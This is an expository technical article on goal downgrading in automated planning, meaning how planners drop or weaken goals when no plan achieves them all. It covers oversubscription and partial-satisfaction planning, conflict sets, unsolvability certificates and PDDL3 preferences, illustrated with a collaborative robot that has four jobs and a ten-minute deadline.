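# Goal downgrading in autonomous planning: giving up goals when no plan can achieve them all

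## What it means to give up a goal in planning

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program called a planner takes a description of the present situation, a list of possible actions and a set of goals, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goals. Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, lists elevator control, greenhouse logistics and robot control among its uses. Sometimes no sequence achieves every goal, because time is short or the goals contradict one another. The planner can then report failure, or it can give up some of the goals or settle for easier versions of them, and plan for what is left. Giving up or weakening goals for this reason is called goal downgrading, and the resulting plan is a downgraded plan.

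### Planning tasks, actions and plans

Much of the field builds on a small formalism called STRIPS. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, define a STRIPS planning task as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is the set of fluents, which are facts that can be true or false, such as "the fixture is loaded". A is the set of actions. I is the initial state, the set of fluents that are true at the start, and G is the set of fluents that must be true at the end.

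An action has preconditions, effects and a cost. The preconditions are facts that must hold before the action can start. The add effects become true and the delete effects become false. Take a robot that loads a fixture, the clamp that holds a part still during machining. The preconditions might be "the fixture is on the rack" and "the gripper is empty". The action adds "the fixture is loaded", deletes "the fixture is on the rack" and costs four minutes. In symbols, carrying out action a in state s produces the state

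(s ∖ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a),

which is the old state without the deleted fluents and with the added ones.

A plan is a sequence of actions in which every action's preconditions hold when it is executed, and whose final state contains all of G. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. If no plan exists, the task is unsolvable. This definition doesn't limit cost, but practical tasks often have a limit, such as a deadline or a battery charge, and a sequence that exceeds it doesn't count as a plan.

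### Ten minutes, eighteen minutes of work

A collaborative robot, designed to share a workspace with people, has 10 minutes to do four jobs. Each job is a goal with a utility, the numerical value of achieving it.

| Job | Time | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: load the fixture | 4 min | 7 |
| B: refit the machine guard | 5 min | 6 |
| C: inspect a batch | 3 min | 6 |
| D: restock the bins | 6 min | 8 |

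The jobs are independent, so the robot can do them in any order and their times add up. Under a hard rule, the robot must also stay out of the shared zone while a person is in it. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) gives a similar safety requirement for a robot arm that works beside a welding machine. If the operator and the robot use the hand-over area at the same time, the robot makes a safety-rated monitored stop and resumes normal operation after the operator has left. The robot therefore loses some of its ten minutes when a person lingers in the zone.

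Without the deadline, the task would be trivial, since doing the four jobs in any order takes 18 minutes and is a plan of cost 18. The ten-minute deadline makes the task unsolvable. Leaving out one job is not enough, because even the three shortest (A, B and C) take 12 minutes. Any two jobs fit except B and D, which take 11. Loading the fixture and restocking the bins takes exactly ten minutes and earns 15 of the 27 available points.

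A classical planner that receives all four goals would report none of this. In Speck's description, it treats the goal as a hard constraint that a plan either accomplishes or doesn't. Smith (2004) complained in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* that existing planners "terminate in failure unless the entire goal can be achieved". Such a planner returns the same failure for a robot that could do more than half of its work as for a robot with a dead battery. That result correctly answers whether all four goals are achievable, but it doesn't tell a supervisor what the robot should do with its ten minutes.

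The complaint is older than Smith's paper. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, held that goals, as planning research usually conceives of them, are not a sufficient basis for choosing what to do. They thought the utilities of decision theory were more adequate, but conceded that these lack many of the computational advantages of goals. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, likewise noted that strict goal satisfaction may be too restrictive a measure of good behaviour, but that goals give a planning problem the structure that algorithms exploit. This is a good reason to keep the goals and soften some of them, as planning research later did.

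Engineers sometimes want a planning task to have no solution. In *Planning Task Shielding*, by Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), the goal describes a state that a system should never reach, such as an application with both an approval and an open escalation. If no plan reaches that state, the system is sound. For a robot with a list of jobs, however, an unsolvable task means that it can't complete them all.

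### Hard goals and soft goals

A hard goal is one that every acceptable plan must achieve. A soft goal is one that a plan may leave unachieved, at a loss of value. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, express this by adding a function u to the planning task, which assigns a positive number to each soft goal. A plan π then scores

Σ u(p) − c(π),

where the sum runs over the soft goals p that the plan achieves and c(π) is the plan's cost. Hard goals stay in G and earn no points; a sequence that misses one of them isn't a plan at all. If the supervisor declares the machine guard a hard goal, for instance, every plan has to spend five of its ten minutes on the guard.

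When every goal is soft, doing nothing is a valid plan, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding a good plan. Keyder and Geffner note that the best plan for a task without hard goals never scores below zero, because the empty plan has zero cost. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, use the fact that every partial plan the search passes through is also valid. The planner can therefore keep the best one so far and return it when time runs out.

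Keyder and Geffner also allow negative utilities, for conditions to avoid. A utility of −10 on "p and q" takes ten points from any plan that ends with both p and q true. Writing the safety rule for the shared zone this way would be a mistake, for two reasons. A plan that earned eleven extra points by violating the rule would beat a plan that respected it. The penalty also applies only to the final state, so a robot that crossed an occupied zone and left again would lose no points. The rule has to be a hard constraint that applies at every step. One simple way to do this is to add "the shared zone is clear" to the preconditions of each action that enters the zone. The monitored stop handles the case where a person walks in after the robot.

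### Four responses to an unsolvable task

A robot and its supervisor have four kinds of response when no plan exists.

- Drop a goal. The robot loads the fixture and restocks the bins, and the guard and the inspection do not happen.
- Weaken a goal, which means replacing it with an easier version. The robot inspects a few parts instead of the whole batch.
- Break a constraint. The robot runs eight minutes over, or drives through the shared zone with someone in it.
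- Change the situation. A worker brings a missing tool, or takes over the guard and the inspection.

Only dropping or weakening a goal counts as goal downgrading. Breaking a constraint or changing the situation leaves the goals unchanged. These cases can be hard to tell apart from the robot's behavior alone. If a worker takes over the guard and the inspection, the robot spends its ten minutes exactly as it would have after dropping those goals, but the machine has its guard back on at the end.

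Pozanco and colleagues illustrate the difference between dropping a goal and weakening it with a truck that has burned more fuel than expected on its way to deliver two packages. The truck can deliver one package and abandon the other, or it can unload both at an intermediate location that it has enough fuel to reach.

An agent can also break constraints unintentionally. In *The Goal after Tomorrow*, Pardo and Straßer study agents that revise their goals while they act. They argue that even partly executing such an agent's plan may lead to foreseeable violations of legal or ethical norms. They propose that the agent instead reason about its goals during planning, before it acts.

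A small literature on "excuses" deals with changing the situation. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) begin with a household robot in a living room. Its owner orders it to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. Pointing out that the job would be possible if the door were unlocked is more helpful than admitting failure. They define an excuse as a statement that a small change to the planning task would permit a plan. The change could be to the goals, the initial state or the set of actions. They set goals aside because simply ignoring a goal would not usually count as an excuse or an explanation, and they note that weakening goals would turn the search into oversubscription planning, Smith's subject. They also set actions aside because there are far too many ways to alter them. They therefore consider only changes to the initial state,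 including objects that may be missing from it.

A toy problem illustrates how Göbelbecker and colleagues rank excuses. A robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Door 1 leads to room 1 and door 2 to room 2, and both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1.

Starting the robot in room 1 would solve the problem, but it doesn't count as an excuse, because an excuse may not change facts that contribute to the goal. Moving both keys to room 0 is an excuse but not an "acceptable" one, since moving either key would be enough. Unlocking door 1 is acceptable but not "good", because the robot could unlock that door itself with the right key, so the key's location explains the locked door. The designer assigns a weight to each change, and the "perfect" excuses are the good ones with the lowest total weight. On the factory floor, "the wrench for the guard is missing"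 could serve as an excuse, but "nobody has refitted the guard yet" could not, because it only restates the goal.

To find excuses, they use an ordinary planner. They add artificial actions that alter the initial state, allow them only before the first real action, and penalize them so heavily that an optimal plan alters as little as possible. They tested this on benchmark tasks made unsolvable by deleting facts or objects. A fast search with no guarantee of optimality found excuses for most tasks within a few seconds, except in a warehouse-storage domain, where larger tasks took minutes or produced no excuse within the limits. An optimal search succeeded on fewer tasks. A robot can therefore often identify what it lacks with modest computation, though this doesn't supply what is missing. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still uses "excuses" for changes that would make an unsolvable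 task solvable.

Whether a task is unsolvable depends partly on which actions the designer includes. *Human Robot Collaborative Assembly Planning* (2020) extends an assembly planner with five types of communication action between the robot and a human. Once asking for a wrench is an action with preconditions and effects, the planner can include it in a plan like any other step, rather than give up the goal that requires the wrench.

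### From telescopes and rovers to a field with several names

Space science strongly influenced research on planning for a subset of the goals. Smith, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, pointed to telescopes such as Hubble, which receive many more observation requests than they can accommodate, and to Mars rovers, which can reach only a few of the rocks that geologists would like to see before time or energy runs out. Scheduling software had dealt with such overloads for years. A conference tutorial, *Planning & Scheduling with Over-subscribed Resources, Preferences, & Soft Constraints* (2007), lists systems for space-shuttle ground processing and Hubble observations from 1994, and later ones for satellite imaging and military airlift. Smith objected that engineers had usually built such systems by hand for a single domain, and that the systems mainly handled scheduling, where the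 jobs are known and only their timing must be decided.

The usual method in practice was greedy. The scheduler took observations in order of importance, added each one that still fitted and discarded the rest. This works reasonably well when the resources a goal needs don't depend on what came before it, but for a rover they do. In one of Smith's examples, a rover has eight units of energy. From its starting point, sampling the first rock takes 7 units, photographing that rock takes 5, and photographing a second rock also takes 5. The rover can both sample and photograph the first rock, because each of those figures includes the same 4-unit drive, which it makes only once. Together the two experiments take 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 units. Adding the separate figures would wrongly suggest that only one experiment is possible, since any two of them total more than eight. The robot with four jobs is an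 easier case because the times for its jobs can simply be added.

Smith called this over-subscription planning. In the same year, van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues (2004) used the name partial satisfaction planning in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* and observed that planning researchers had paid such problems very little attention. Benton and colleagues describe the difference between the two terms as one of emphasis. "Over-subscription" stresses that the planner cannot achieve all the goals, whereas "partial satisfaction" also includes cases where it could, but some goals are not worth the resources they require. In their example, a truck with three packages cannot deliver to four addresses, however much fuel it carries. Another truck might be able to reach every address but skip a remote one because the delivery isn't worth the fuel. Strictly,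 only the first truck needs goal downgrading, although the same algorithms handle both cases.

In current usage, oversubscription planning looks for the highest total utility within a fixed cost limit, while net-benefit planning looks for the highest total utility minus cost. *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) treats both as types of partial satisfaction planning. The four-job example is oversubscription planning because the minutes are limited and nobody has to decide how many points a minute is worth.

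The 2007 tutorial raised the question of whether giving up goals is a distinct planning problem, since a scheduler that prefers shorter schedules already has soft preferences. One answer is that such a scheduler still does all the jobs, while a planner that gives up a goal leaves something undone.

Related work goes by other names. The organisers of the 2006 planning competition added soft constraints to the standard planning language, PDDL, as "preferences" with a penalty for violating them. *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior (Extended Version)* (2020) describes a controller that degrades its "level of service" when the designer's assumptions about the environment fail. Research on agents that select and revise their own goals is called goal reasoning. Pozanco and colleagues group goal changes with changes to actions and initial states as "counterfactual reasoning", and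 report that no unified terminology exists for approaches that depart from the original task. "Goal downgrading" is not a standard term. A web search and two arXiv searches found no planning paper that uses it, so better search terms are "oversubscription", "partial satisfaction", "soft goals" and "goal relaxation".

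## Finding which goals conflict

A planner has good reason to drop a goal only if no plan achieves all of its goals. Showing that no such plan exists is harder than finding one, and it doesn't by itself identify which goals conflict.

### Proving that no plan exists

Showing that no plan exists is harder than checking a plan, which only requires carrying out its actions in order and seeing whether the goals hold at the end. The planner has to rule out every possible sequence of actions. One way is to generate every state that the actions can reach from the start. If none of those states satisfies all the goals, the task is unsolvable.

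For the robot with four jobs and ten minutes, a state can consist of the jobs finished so far and the minutes used. If the robot does each job at most once, it can reach only ten states: one with no jobs done, four with one job done and five with two jobs done. The sixth pair, B and D, doesn't fit in ten minutes, and no pair leaves enough time for a third job. None of the ten states has all four jobs done, which proves that the task has no plan.

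Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, turned this kind of argument into a certificate that a separate program can check. An inductive certificate is a set S of states that meets three conditions:

- S contains the initial state.
- S contains no goal state.
- No action leads from a state in S to a state outside S.

An agent that starts in S can never leave it, so it never reaches the goal. The robot's ten states form such a set. In larger tasks, S may include states that the agent could never reach, and the planner can describe S with a compact logical formula instead of a list. The definition ignores action costs, so the state here has to include the minutes used.

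Without a certificate, users can only trust the planner blindly, as Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) note in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*. In the experiments of Eriksson and colleagues, checking the certificates took a lot of computation but was feasible. They later proposed a more flexible format in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, where a proof derives unsolvability by applying fixed rules to statements that a program can verify. The first planning competition for unsolvable tasks discouraged guessing with a rule that a planner could be disqualified from a domain for wrongly declaring one of its tasks unsolvable.

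A search that hits its time limit doesn't prove that no plan exists. Even a search that finishes may not prove this, because some planners skip actions that look unhelpful. In *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014), researchers reran the planner FF on more than 100,000 business-process tasks for which it had found no plan, this time without skipping actions and with 30 minutes per task instead of ten. They found that 52.52% of the tasks were unsolvable and 43 tasks had a plan, while 47.43% remained undecided.

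A program that treats a timeout as proof that goals conflict can rule out a good plan. Suppose the planner runs out of time while testing whether the robot can load the fixture and refit the guard, and the program records this pair as impossible. Every downgraded plan will then leave out one of the two jobs, although the robot can do both in nine minutes. A program that looks for conflicts therefore needs a third answer, "unknown", besides "solvable" and "unsolvable".

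### Conflicts and the ways to resolve them

The proof for the four jobs shows only that they don't all fit. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of goal set to describe conflicts more specifically. Let G be the set of all goals and, for any subset X of G, let τ(X) be the planning task whose goals are X.

- C ⊆ G is a **minimal unsolvable subset** if τ(C) is unsolvable, but τ(C′) is solvable for every C′ ⊊ C.
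- R ⊆ G is a **minimal correction set** if τ(G ∖ R) is solvable, but τ(G ∖ R′) is unsolvable for every R′ ⊊ R.

A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, though removing any one of them makes the rest achievable. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal resolves every conflict, with no goal removed needlessly. Fouilhé and colleagues illustrate both with a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both fall in the evening, so they form the only minimal unsolvable subset. Dropping either one resolves the conflict, so there are two minimal correction sets, one containing dinner and the other containing the match. Shopping appears in none of these sets.

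Every single job fits into the robot's ten minutes. The pairs and triples take these times:

| Jobs | Minutes | Fits in 10? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9 | yes |
| A, C | 7 | yes |
| A, D | 10 | yes |
| B, C | 8 | yes |
| B, D | 11 | no |
| C, D | 9 | yes |
| A, B, C | 12 | no |
| A, B, D | 15 | no |
| A, C, D | 13 | no |
| B, C, D | 14 | no |

{B,D} is a minimal unsolvable subset because each job fits on its own. {A,B,C} and {A,C,D} are also minimal unsolvable subsets because every pair of jobs in them fits. {A,B,D} and {B,C,D} are unsolvable but not minimal, since both contain {B,D}.

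The robot has to drop at least two jobs, because no three fit together. Five pairs do fit, and the two jobs that each pair leaves out form a correction set: {C,D}, {B,D}, {B,C}, {A,D} and {A,B}. Dropping A and C doesn't help, because the remaining jobs, B and D, don't fit together.

The correction sets also follow from the conflicts alone. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if it stops being a hitting set when any element is removed. Writing MUS(G) and MCS(G) for the collections of all minimal unsolvable subsets and all minimal correction sets, Fouilhé and colleagues state the relation as

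MCS(G) = HIT(MUS(G)),

where HIT gives all minimal hitting sets.

A plan that achieves a set of goals also achieves every subset of it, so a set of goals is unsolvable exactly when it contains a minimal unsolvable subset, called a conflict. Dropping a set of goals R therefore makes the task solvable exactly when R contains at least one goal from every conflict.

The robot has to drop at least one goal from each of the conflicts {B,D}, {A,B,C} and {A,C,D}. The first conflict requires it to drop B or D. If it drops B, only {A,C,D} remains, so it must also drop A, C or D. If it drops D, only {A,B,C} remains, so it must also drop A, B or C. This gives the minimal hitting sets {A,B}, {B,C}, {B,D}, {A,D} and {C,D}, the same five sets as before. The minimal conflicts are also the minimal hitting sets of the correction sets, as *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic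 Scenarios* (2024) states for logical formulas.

Some goals conflict even when resources are plentiful. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives an example with two trucks, five packages and 11 desired plan properties, which has ten minimal unsolvable subsets. Half of these involve routes, such as the conflict between keeping the red truck off a certain road and using one truck for two particular packages. One subset, however, requires the same package to end up at both the post office and the packing station. This conflict would remain however much fuel the trucks had, whereas more fuel might resolve some of the others.

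### Searching for conflicts

Finding one conflict takes relatively little computation. A planner can start from an unsolvable set and try removing each goal in turn, putting a goal back if the remaining set becomes solvable. Removing A from {A,B,C,D} leaves 14 minutes of work, which is still too many, so A stays out. Removing B as well leaves nine minutes, which is achievable, so B goes back. C stays out because B and D still take 11 minutes, and D goes back because B alone is achievable. After one test per goal, the result is {B,D}. Trying D first, then A, B and C, would give {A,B,C} instead.

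Logicians call this step shrinking. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) divides the methods for listing all minimal conflicts between logical constraints into two families. One repeatedly picks an unsatisfiable set and shrinks it, while the other computes correction sets and uses the hitting-set relation to find the conflicts from them.

Each test of a goal set can require a full search for a plan. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of organising these tests to find every conflict.

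*Systematic weakening* starts by calling a planner on the full set of goals. Whenever a set is unsolvable, it tests every subset formed by removing one goal. For the robot, the full set and all four triples fail, so the program tests the six pairs. Only {B,D} fails, so it then tests B and D individually. This takes 13 planner calls for a task with 16 possible goal sets. The conflicts are the unsolvable sets that become solvable whichever goal is removed.

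*Systematic strengthening* starts with no goals and adds one at a time, but stops adding to a set once it is unsolvable. For the robot, it tests 15 sets: the empty set, four single jobs, six pairs and four triples. It then discards any unsolvable set that contains a smaller unsolvable set. Eifler and colleagues expect weakening to do better when most goals fit together, and strengthening when only a few do. With either method, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of goals in the worst case.

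These calls repeat much of the same work because only the goals change between them. Eifler and colleagues had already avoided some of this repetition by passing what the planner learned about dead ends from one call to the next. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, presents two methods that each explore the states only once.

Their symbolic method stores all the states reachable within the cost limit in a binary decision diagram, a graph that can represent a very large set of states compactly. To test {B,D}, the program intersects this set with the states where B and D are both done. If the intersection is empty, the pair is unsolvable. The program still has to go through the goal sets, but each test is an operation on a diagram instead of a new search.

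The other method runs a single ordinary search and keeps a list of the largest goal combinations reached so far. For the robot, the final list is {A,B}, {A,C}, {A,D}, {B,C} and {C,D}. Subtracting each from the full set of goals gives the five correction sets.

To find the conflicts from this list, the paper extends each set on it by one goal in every possible way and keeps the results that contain no smaller result. For the robot, this produces the four triples but misses the conflict {B,D}, because adding a job to a solvable pair always gives a set of three. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, by Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, describes a safer procedure. It tests goal sets from the smallest up and counts a set as solvable if some set on the list contains it. They credit this procedure to the earlier paper, so the error may be only in that paper's description and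 not in the program.

The single search can also abandon any state that cannot lead to a new combination. Suppose it has recorded all five pairs and now considers restocking the bins first, which leaves four minutes. The robot could then load the fixture or inspect the batch, but not both, and the list already contains both outcomes. A simple estimate of the time for each job separately doesn't rule out doing both, because each fits into four minutes. An estimate that also covers the two jobs together gives seven minutes, so the search can skip the state. The joint estimate prunes more states but takes longer to compute.

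### How well the algorithms scale

Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues tested both methods on 1,517 tasks from 45 planning-competition domains, including elevators, logistics, Mars rovers and the card game Freecell. All the goals were soft, and the cost limit was a fraction of the cost of the best known plan. They excluded tasks with 32 or more goals and allowed 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. The table shows the number of tasks for which each method found every conflict. The single search used the simple estimate.

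| Cost limit | Best earlier method | Single search | Symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of best known cost | 1,026 | 1,189 | 1,152 |
| 50% | 690 | 917 | 866 |
| 75% | 522 | 745 | 729 |

A looser limit makes the analysis harder because the planner can reach more states. At the 75% limit, the single search completed only 573 tasks with the estimate that takes more computation, so the extra computation wasn't worthwhile.

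The symbolic method did clearly better on another set of 1,600 tasks, in which the original goals had to be met and the conflicts were between extra wishes, such as having one truck deliver two particular packages. At the tightest limit, the symbolic method completed 1,533 tasks, against 1,287 for the single search with the simple estimate and 901 for the best earlier method. Eifler and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of wishes per task. The diagram handles many states well, but the program still has to go through the combinations of goals.

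They also varied the number of wishes from one to ten on larger tasks. When the wishes concerned the order or timing of events, the symbolic method completed ten Blocksworld tasks with one wish, three with five wishes and none with eight. In a purchasing domain, the number of completed tasks fell only from ten to eight. They consider the analysis reasonably effective for up to four or five such wishes, sometimes more.

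The published tables give the number of completed tasks, while individual running times appear only in charts. Half an hour may be acceptable for planning a rover's next day, but it is too long for a robot that has ten minutes in total. However, four independent jobs are a much smaller problem than these benchmarks.

A supervisor who asks about a particular goal needs only part of the analysis. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues treat that goal as hard, meaning every plan must achieve it, and look for conflicts among the others. If the guard has to go back on, five minutes remain for the other goals. That is too little time to restock the bins, even if the robot does nothing else, and loading the fixture conflicts with inspecting the batch. The robot therefore has to give up restocking and either loading or inspecting. The search is easier because there are fewer soft goals to combine, and in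 the experiments it became faster as the questions named more goals.

### Why there can be so many conflicts

Even a perfect algorithm may have to produce a very long list. With 20 one-minute jobs and a nine-minute limit, any nine jobs fit but no ten do, so each of the 184,756 sets of ten jobs is a minimal unsolvable subset. The correction sets are the 167,960 sets of 11 jobs. If the limit stays at just under half of the jobs, each additional job roughly doubles both numbers.

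Competition tasks often have few conflicts between goals. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues never found more than two per task in two transport domains, but one task in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, had 3,060.

A long list of conflicts can sometimes be summarized simply. In a Freecell task with four suits to finish, any three suits conflict, so the four resulting sets together mean that at most two suits can be finished. Eifler and colleagues left finding such summaries automatically to future work. *Exploiting Symmetries in MUS Computation (Extended version)* (2024) investigates how to detect and use interchangeable parts when computing conflicts between logical constraints. Jobs in a factory may also be interchangeable, for example when a robot has to inspect eight identical batches.

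### How far a limit would have to move

A conflict set identifies which goals conflict, but not how close they are to being achievable together. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann therefore calculate the smallest relaxation of a limit that removes a conflict. In their example, a rover cannot upload two particular samples because the relay satellite accepts data only between times 4 and 6. To upload both, the rover would need the window to open three time units earlier or close one unit later.

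For the factory robot, the conflict {B,D} disappears when the time limit is raised to 11 minutes, {A,B,C} at 12 and {A,C,D} at 13. All four jobs still don't fit into 13 minutes, because once B and D fit together, {A,B,D} and {B,C,D} become minimal conflicts, which disappear only at 15 and 14 minutes. Extending the deadline by one minute therefore resolves the only two-job conflict, but the robot still can't complete any three jobs in time.

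The simplest way to compute these relaxations is to repeat the conflict analysis for every possible limit. Eifler and colleagues save work by reusing earlier results, since any goals achievable under a tight limit remain achievable under a looser one. With two hours per task, carrying over the solvable goal sets raised the number of completed tasks from 61 to 81 out of 160 when the limits concerned resources such as fuel. Carrying over the explored states as well completed only 52 of those tasks, but it worked better for time windows, completing 293 of 408 tasks instead of 205.

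### The same search in fault diagnosis

Fault diagnosis has the same structure. Suppose two lamps share a battery and both stay dark. The battery and lamp 1 cannot both be working, and the battery and lamp 2 cannot both be working, so these two pairs are the conflicts. Their minimal hitting sets, {battery} and {lamp 1, lamp 2}, are the two minimal diagnoses, meaning that either the battery is dead or both lamps are broken. The assumption that a part works corresponds to a goal, and a set of faults to a correction set.

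Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis used conflicts in this way to narrow down the possible faults in systems such as circuits. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux, 2023) extends it to systems that change over time, where the same fault can occur repeatedly and the order of faults may matter. One of its strategies tests the preferred explanations first, such as those with the fewest faults, and uses each conflict to rule out many other explanations at once. Eifler and colleagues point out that earlier work by the same group could treat the largest solvable goal sets as preferred diagnoses.

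A minimal diagnosis isn't necessarily the smallest one. In the lamp example, although {battery} has fewer parts, {lamp 1, lamp 2} is also minimal because neither broken lamp alone would explain what the engineer sees. Similarly, one minimal correction set may contain a single goal and another may contain five.

However, an engineer can measure the battery to find out which diagnosis is true, whereas no measurement will show which jobs the robot ought to drop. Eifler and colleagues deliberately leave goal values out of their analysis because they assume that users find it hard to specify their preferences. If every job is worth something and unused minutes are worth nothing, the robot only has to choose among the five correction sets, since any other workable choice drops a job needlessly. Dropping B and C earns the most points but leaves the machine without a guard. Dropping C and D earns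 two points fewer and puts the guard back on.

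## Deciding which goals matter most

The conflict analysis narrows the robot's sensible choices to five pairs of jobs but doesn't rank them. To choose one, the robot needs a rule for comparing plans. Three common rules each select a different pair, even in this small example.

### Points, minutes and the price of a minute

In oversubscription planning, the robot looks for the plan π that gives

max Σ u(p) subject to c(π) ≤ b,

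where u and c are utility and cost, as before, and b is the limit, here ten minutes. In net-benefit planning, it looks for

max Σ u(p) − c(π).

The net-benefit formula contains no limit, but the robot's deadline applies whichever rule it follows, so it chooses among the same five pairs.

| Jobs done | Minutes | Utility | Utility minus minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| C, D | 9 | 14 | 5 |
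| A, C | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| A, B | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| B, C | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The robot maximizes utility by loading the fixture and restocking the bins (A and D). It maximizes net benefit by loading the fixture and inspecting the batch (A and C), because restocking instead of inspecting would earn two more points but take three more minutes. The robot has to give up jobs only because of the deadline. Every job earns more points than it takes minutes, so without a deadline, doing all four would give the highest net benefit, 27 − 18 = 9.

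Subtracting minutes from points deducts one point per minute, a rate nobody in the example deliberately chose. A more general score is Σ u(p) − λc(π), where λ is the number of points deducted per minute. If λ is below 2/3, A and D score highest. Between 2/3 and 1.75, A and C score highest. Between 1.75 and 2, the robot should only inspect the batch, and above 2 it should do nothing. If a programmer converts the durations to seconds but leaves the utilities alone, the score deducts 60 points per minute and the robot will do nothing.

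Doubling every utility doesn't change the oversubscription winner, but it changes the net-benefit winner to A and D, which score 30 − 10 = 20 against 26 − 7 = 19 for A and C. The oversubscription rule depends only on how large the utilities are relative to each other, while net benefit also depends on how large they are relative to cost.

A supervisor who regards C and D as a good compromise can't get that plan by adjusting the penalty per minute, even though no other plan earns 14 points in nine minutes. The penalty would have to be more than one point for C and D to beat A and D, but less than half a point for it to beat A and C. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of weighted sums, which cannot capture non-convex regions of the Pareto front. The Pareto front is the set of options that can't improve on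 one measure without getting worse on another.

Which rule is better depends on whether the robot can use the time left over. If it would stand idle until the ten minutes are up, saving three of them has no value, and utility alone is the better measure. If it could start another job early, net benefit makes more sense.

### Goals that are worth more together

Both rules have so far added up the jobs' utilities as if each job had a fixed value. In practice, a loaded fixture may be of little use while the guard is off, because nobody can start the machine. A more general utility function adds a term for combinations of goals:

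U(S) = Σ f(T), summed over all T ⊆ S.

Here S is the set of goals that the plan achieves, and f(T) is the value that the goals in T contribute jointly. For a single job, f is the utility from the original table. Suppose that f({A,B}) = 3, a bonus for having both the fixture loaded and the guard back on. The pair A and B is then worth 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 points and takes nine minutes. It wins on both utility (16 against 15) and net benefit (7 against 6), so both rules now select a plan that puts the guard back on.

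The extra term can also be negative. If two inspections would reveal the same defects, the second adds little, and a negative term prevents the planner from counting the information twice. These dependencies are between the values of goals, but a planning task can also contain dependencies between their costs. Smith's rover, for example, drives to a rock once for two experiments, so the experiments share the cost of the drive.

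With 20 goals, a complete table would need a value for each of the 1,048,576 possible sets of goals. If only single goals and pairs matter, 210 values are enough, and most of the values for pairs will usually be zero.

### Preferences in PDDL3

PDDL3, the version of the planning language that introduced preferences, lets a designer name each soft goal and charge a penalty for missing it. The robot's four jobs could look like this:

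```
(:goal (and
  (preference A (fixture-loaded))
  (preference B (guard-fitted))
  (preference C (batch-inspected))
  (preference D (bins-restocked))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (* 7 (is-violated A)) (* 6 (is-violated B))
     (* 6 (is-violated C)) (* 8 (is-violated D))))
```

The expression `(is-violated B)` is 1 if the plan leaves the guard off and 0 otherwise. Loading the fixture and restocking the bins therefore incurs 6 + 6 = 12 penalty points, the 27 available points minus the 15 earned. Minimizing penalties selects the same plan as maximizing utility. The net-benefit version adds the plan's duration to the metric, so A and C score 14 + 7 = 21, and A and D score 12 + 10 = 22. A fifth preference, for having the fixture loaded and the guard fitted, would express the three-point bonus. The deadline is a hard limit, so it doesn't belong in the metric.

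PDDL3 preferences can also cover what happens during the plan. The operators `always`, `sometime` and `within` require a condition to hold throughout the plan, at some point in it or by a given time. Without the keyword `preference`, such a condition is a hard constraint. The rule about the shared zone can also be stated this way.

Ordering conditions need care when the planner may drop goals. The condition `(sometime-before (bins-restocked) (batch-inspected))` requires the robot to inspect the batch before the bins are full. A plan that never restocks the bins satisfies it automatically. Adding this preference to improve the order of work therefore also adds a small advantage to plans that leave the bins empty.

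A PDDL3 metric produces a single number, and the language has no separate notation for a priority like "the guard comes before everything else". A designer has to express that priority through the weights or make the guard a hard goal.

### Strict priority

In a lexicographic order, the designer ranks the goals instead of giving them points. A lower goal counts only if two plans are equal on every goal above it. Suppose the order is B, A, C, D, and we write 1 for each goal a plan achieves and 0 for each goal it doesn't. A plan that achieves A and B is then (1,1,0,0), and a plan that achieves B and C is (1,0,1,0). The first plan wins because both achieve B, but only the first achieves A.

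The robot can find the winning set by going down the list and keeping each goal that fits with those already kept. The guard and the fixture both fit, for a total of nine minutes. Inspecting the batch would bring the total to 12 minutes and restocking the bins would bring it to 15, so the robot drops both, which leaves B and A as the winning set.

This resembles the greedy scheduling that Smith criticized, but here it gives the exact answer, provided the planner checks at each step whether a plan can achieve all the goals it has kept, instead of adding up separate cost estimates.

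When each goal is either achieved or not, ordinary weights can reproduce a strict order. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for B, A, C and D work because each weight exceeds the sum of the smaller ones. With 20 goals, the largest weight would be 524,288. A designer could enter such weights in a PDDL3 metric, but the weights would no longer show what the jobs are worth.

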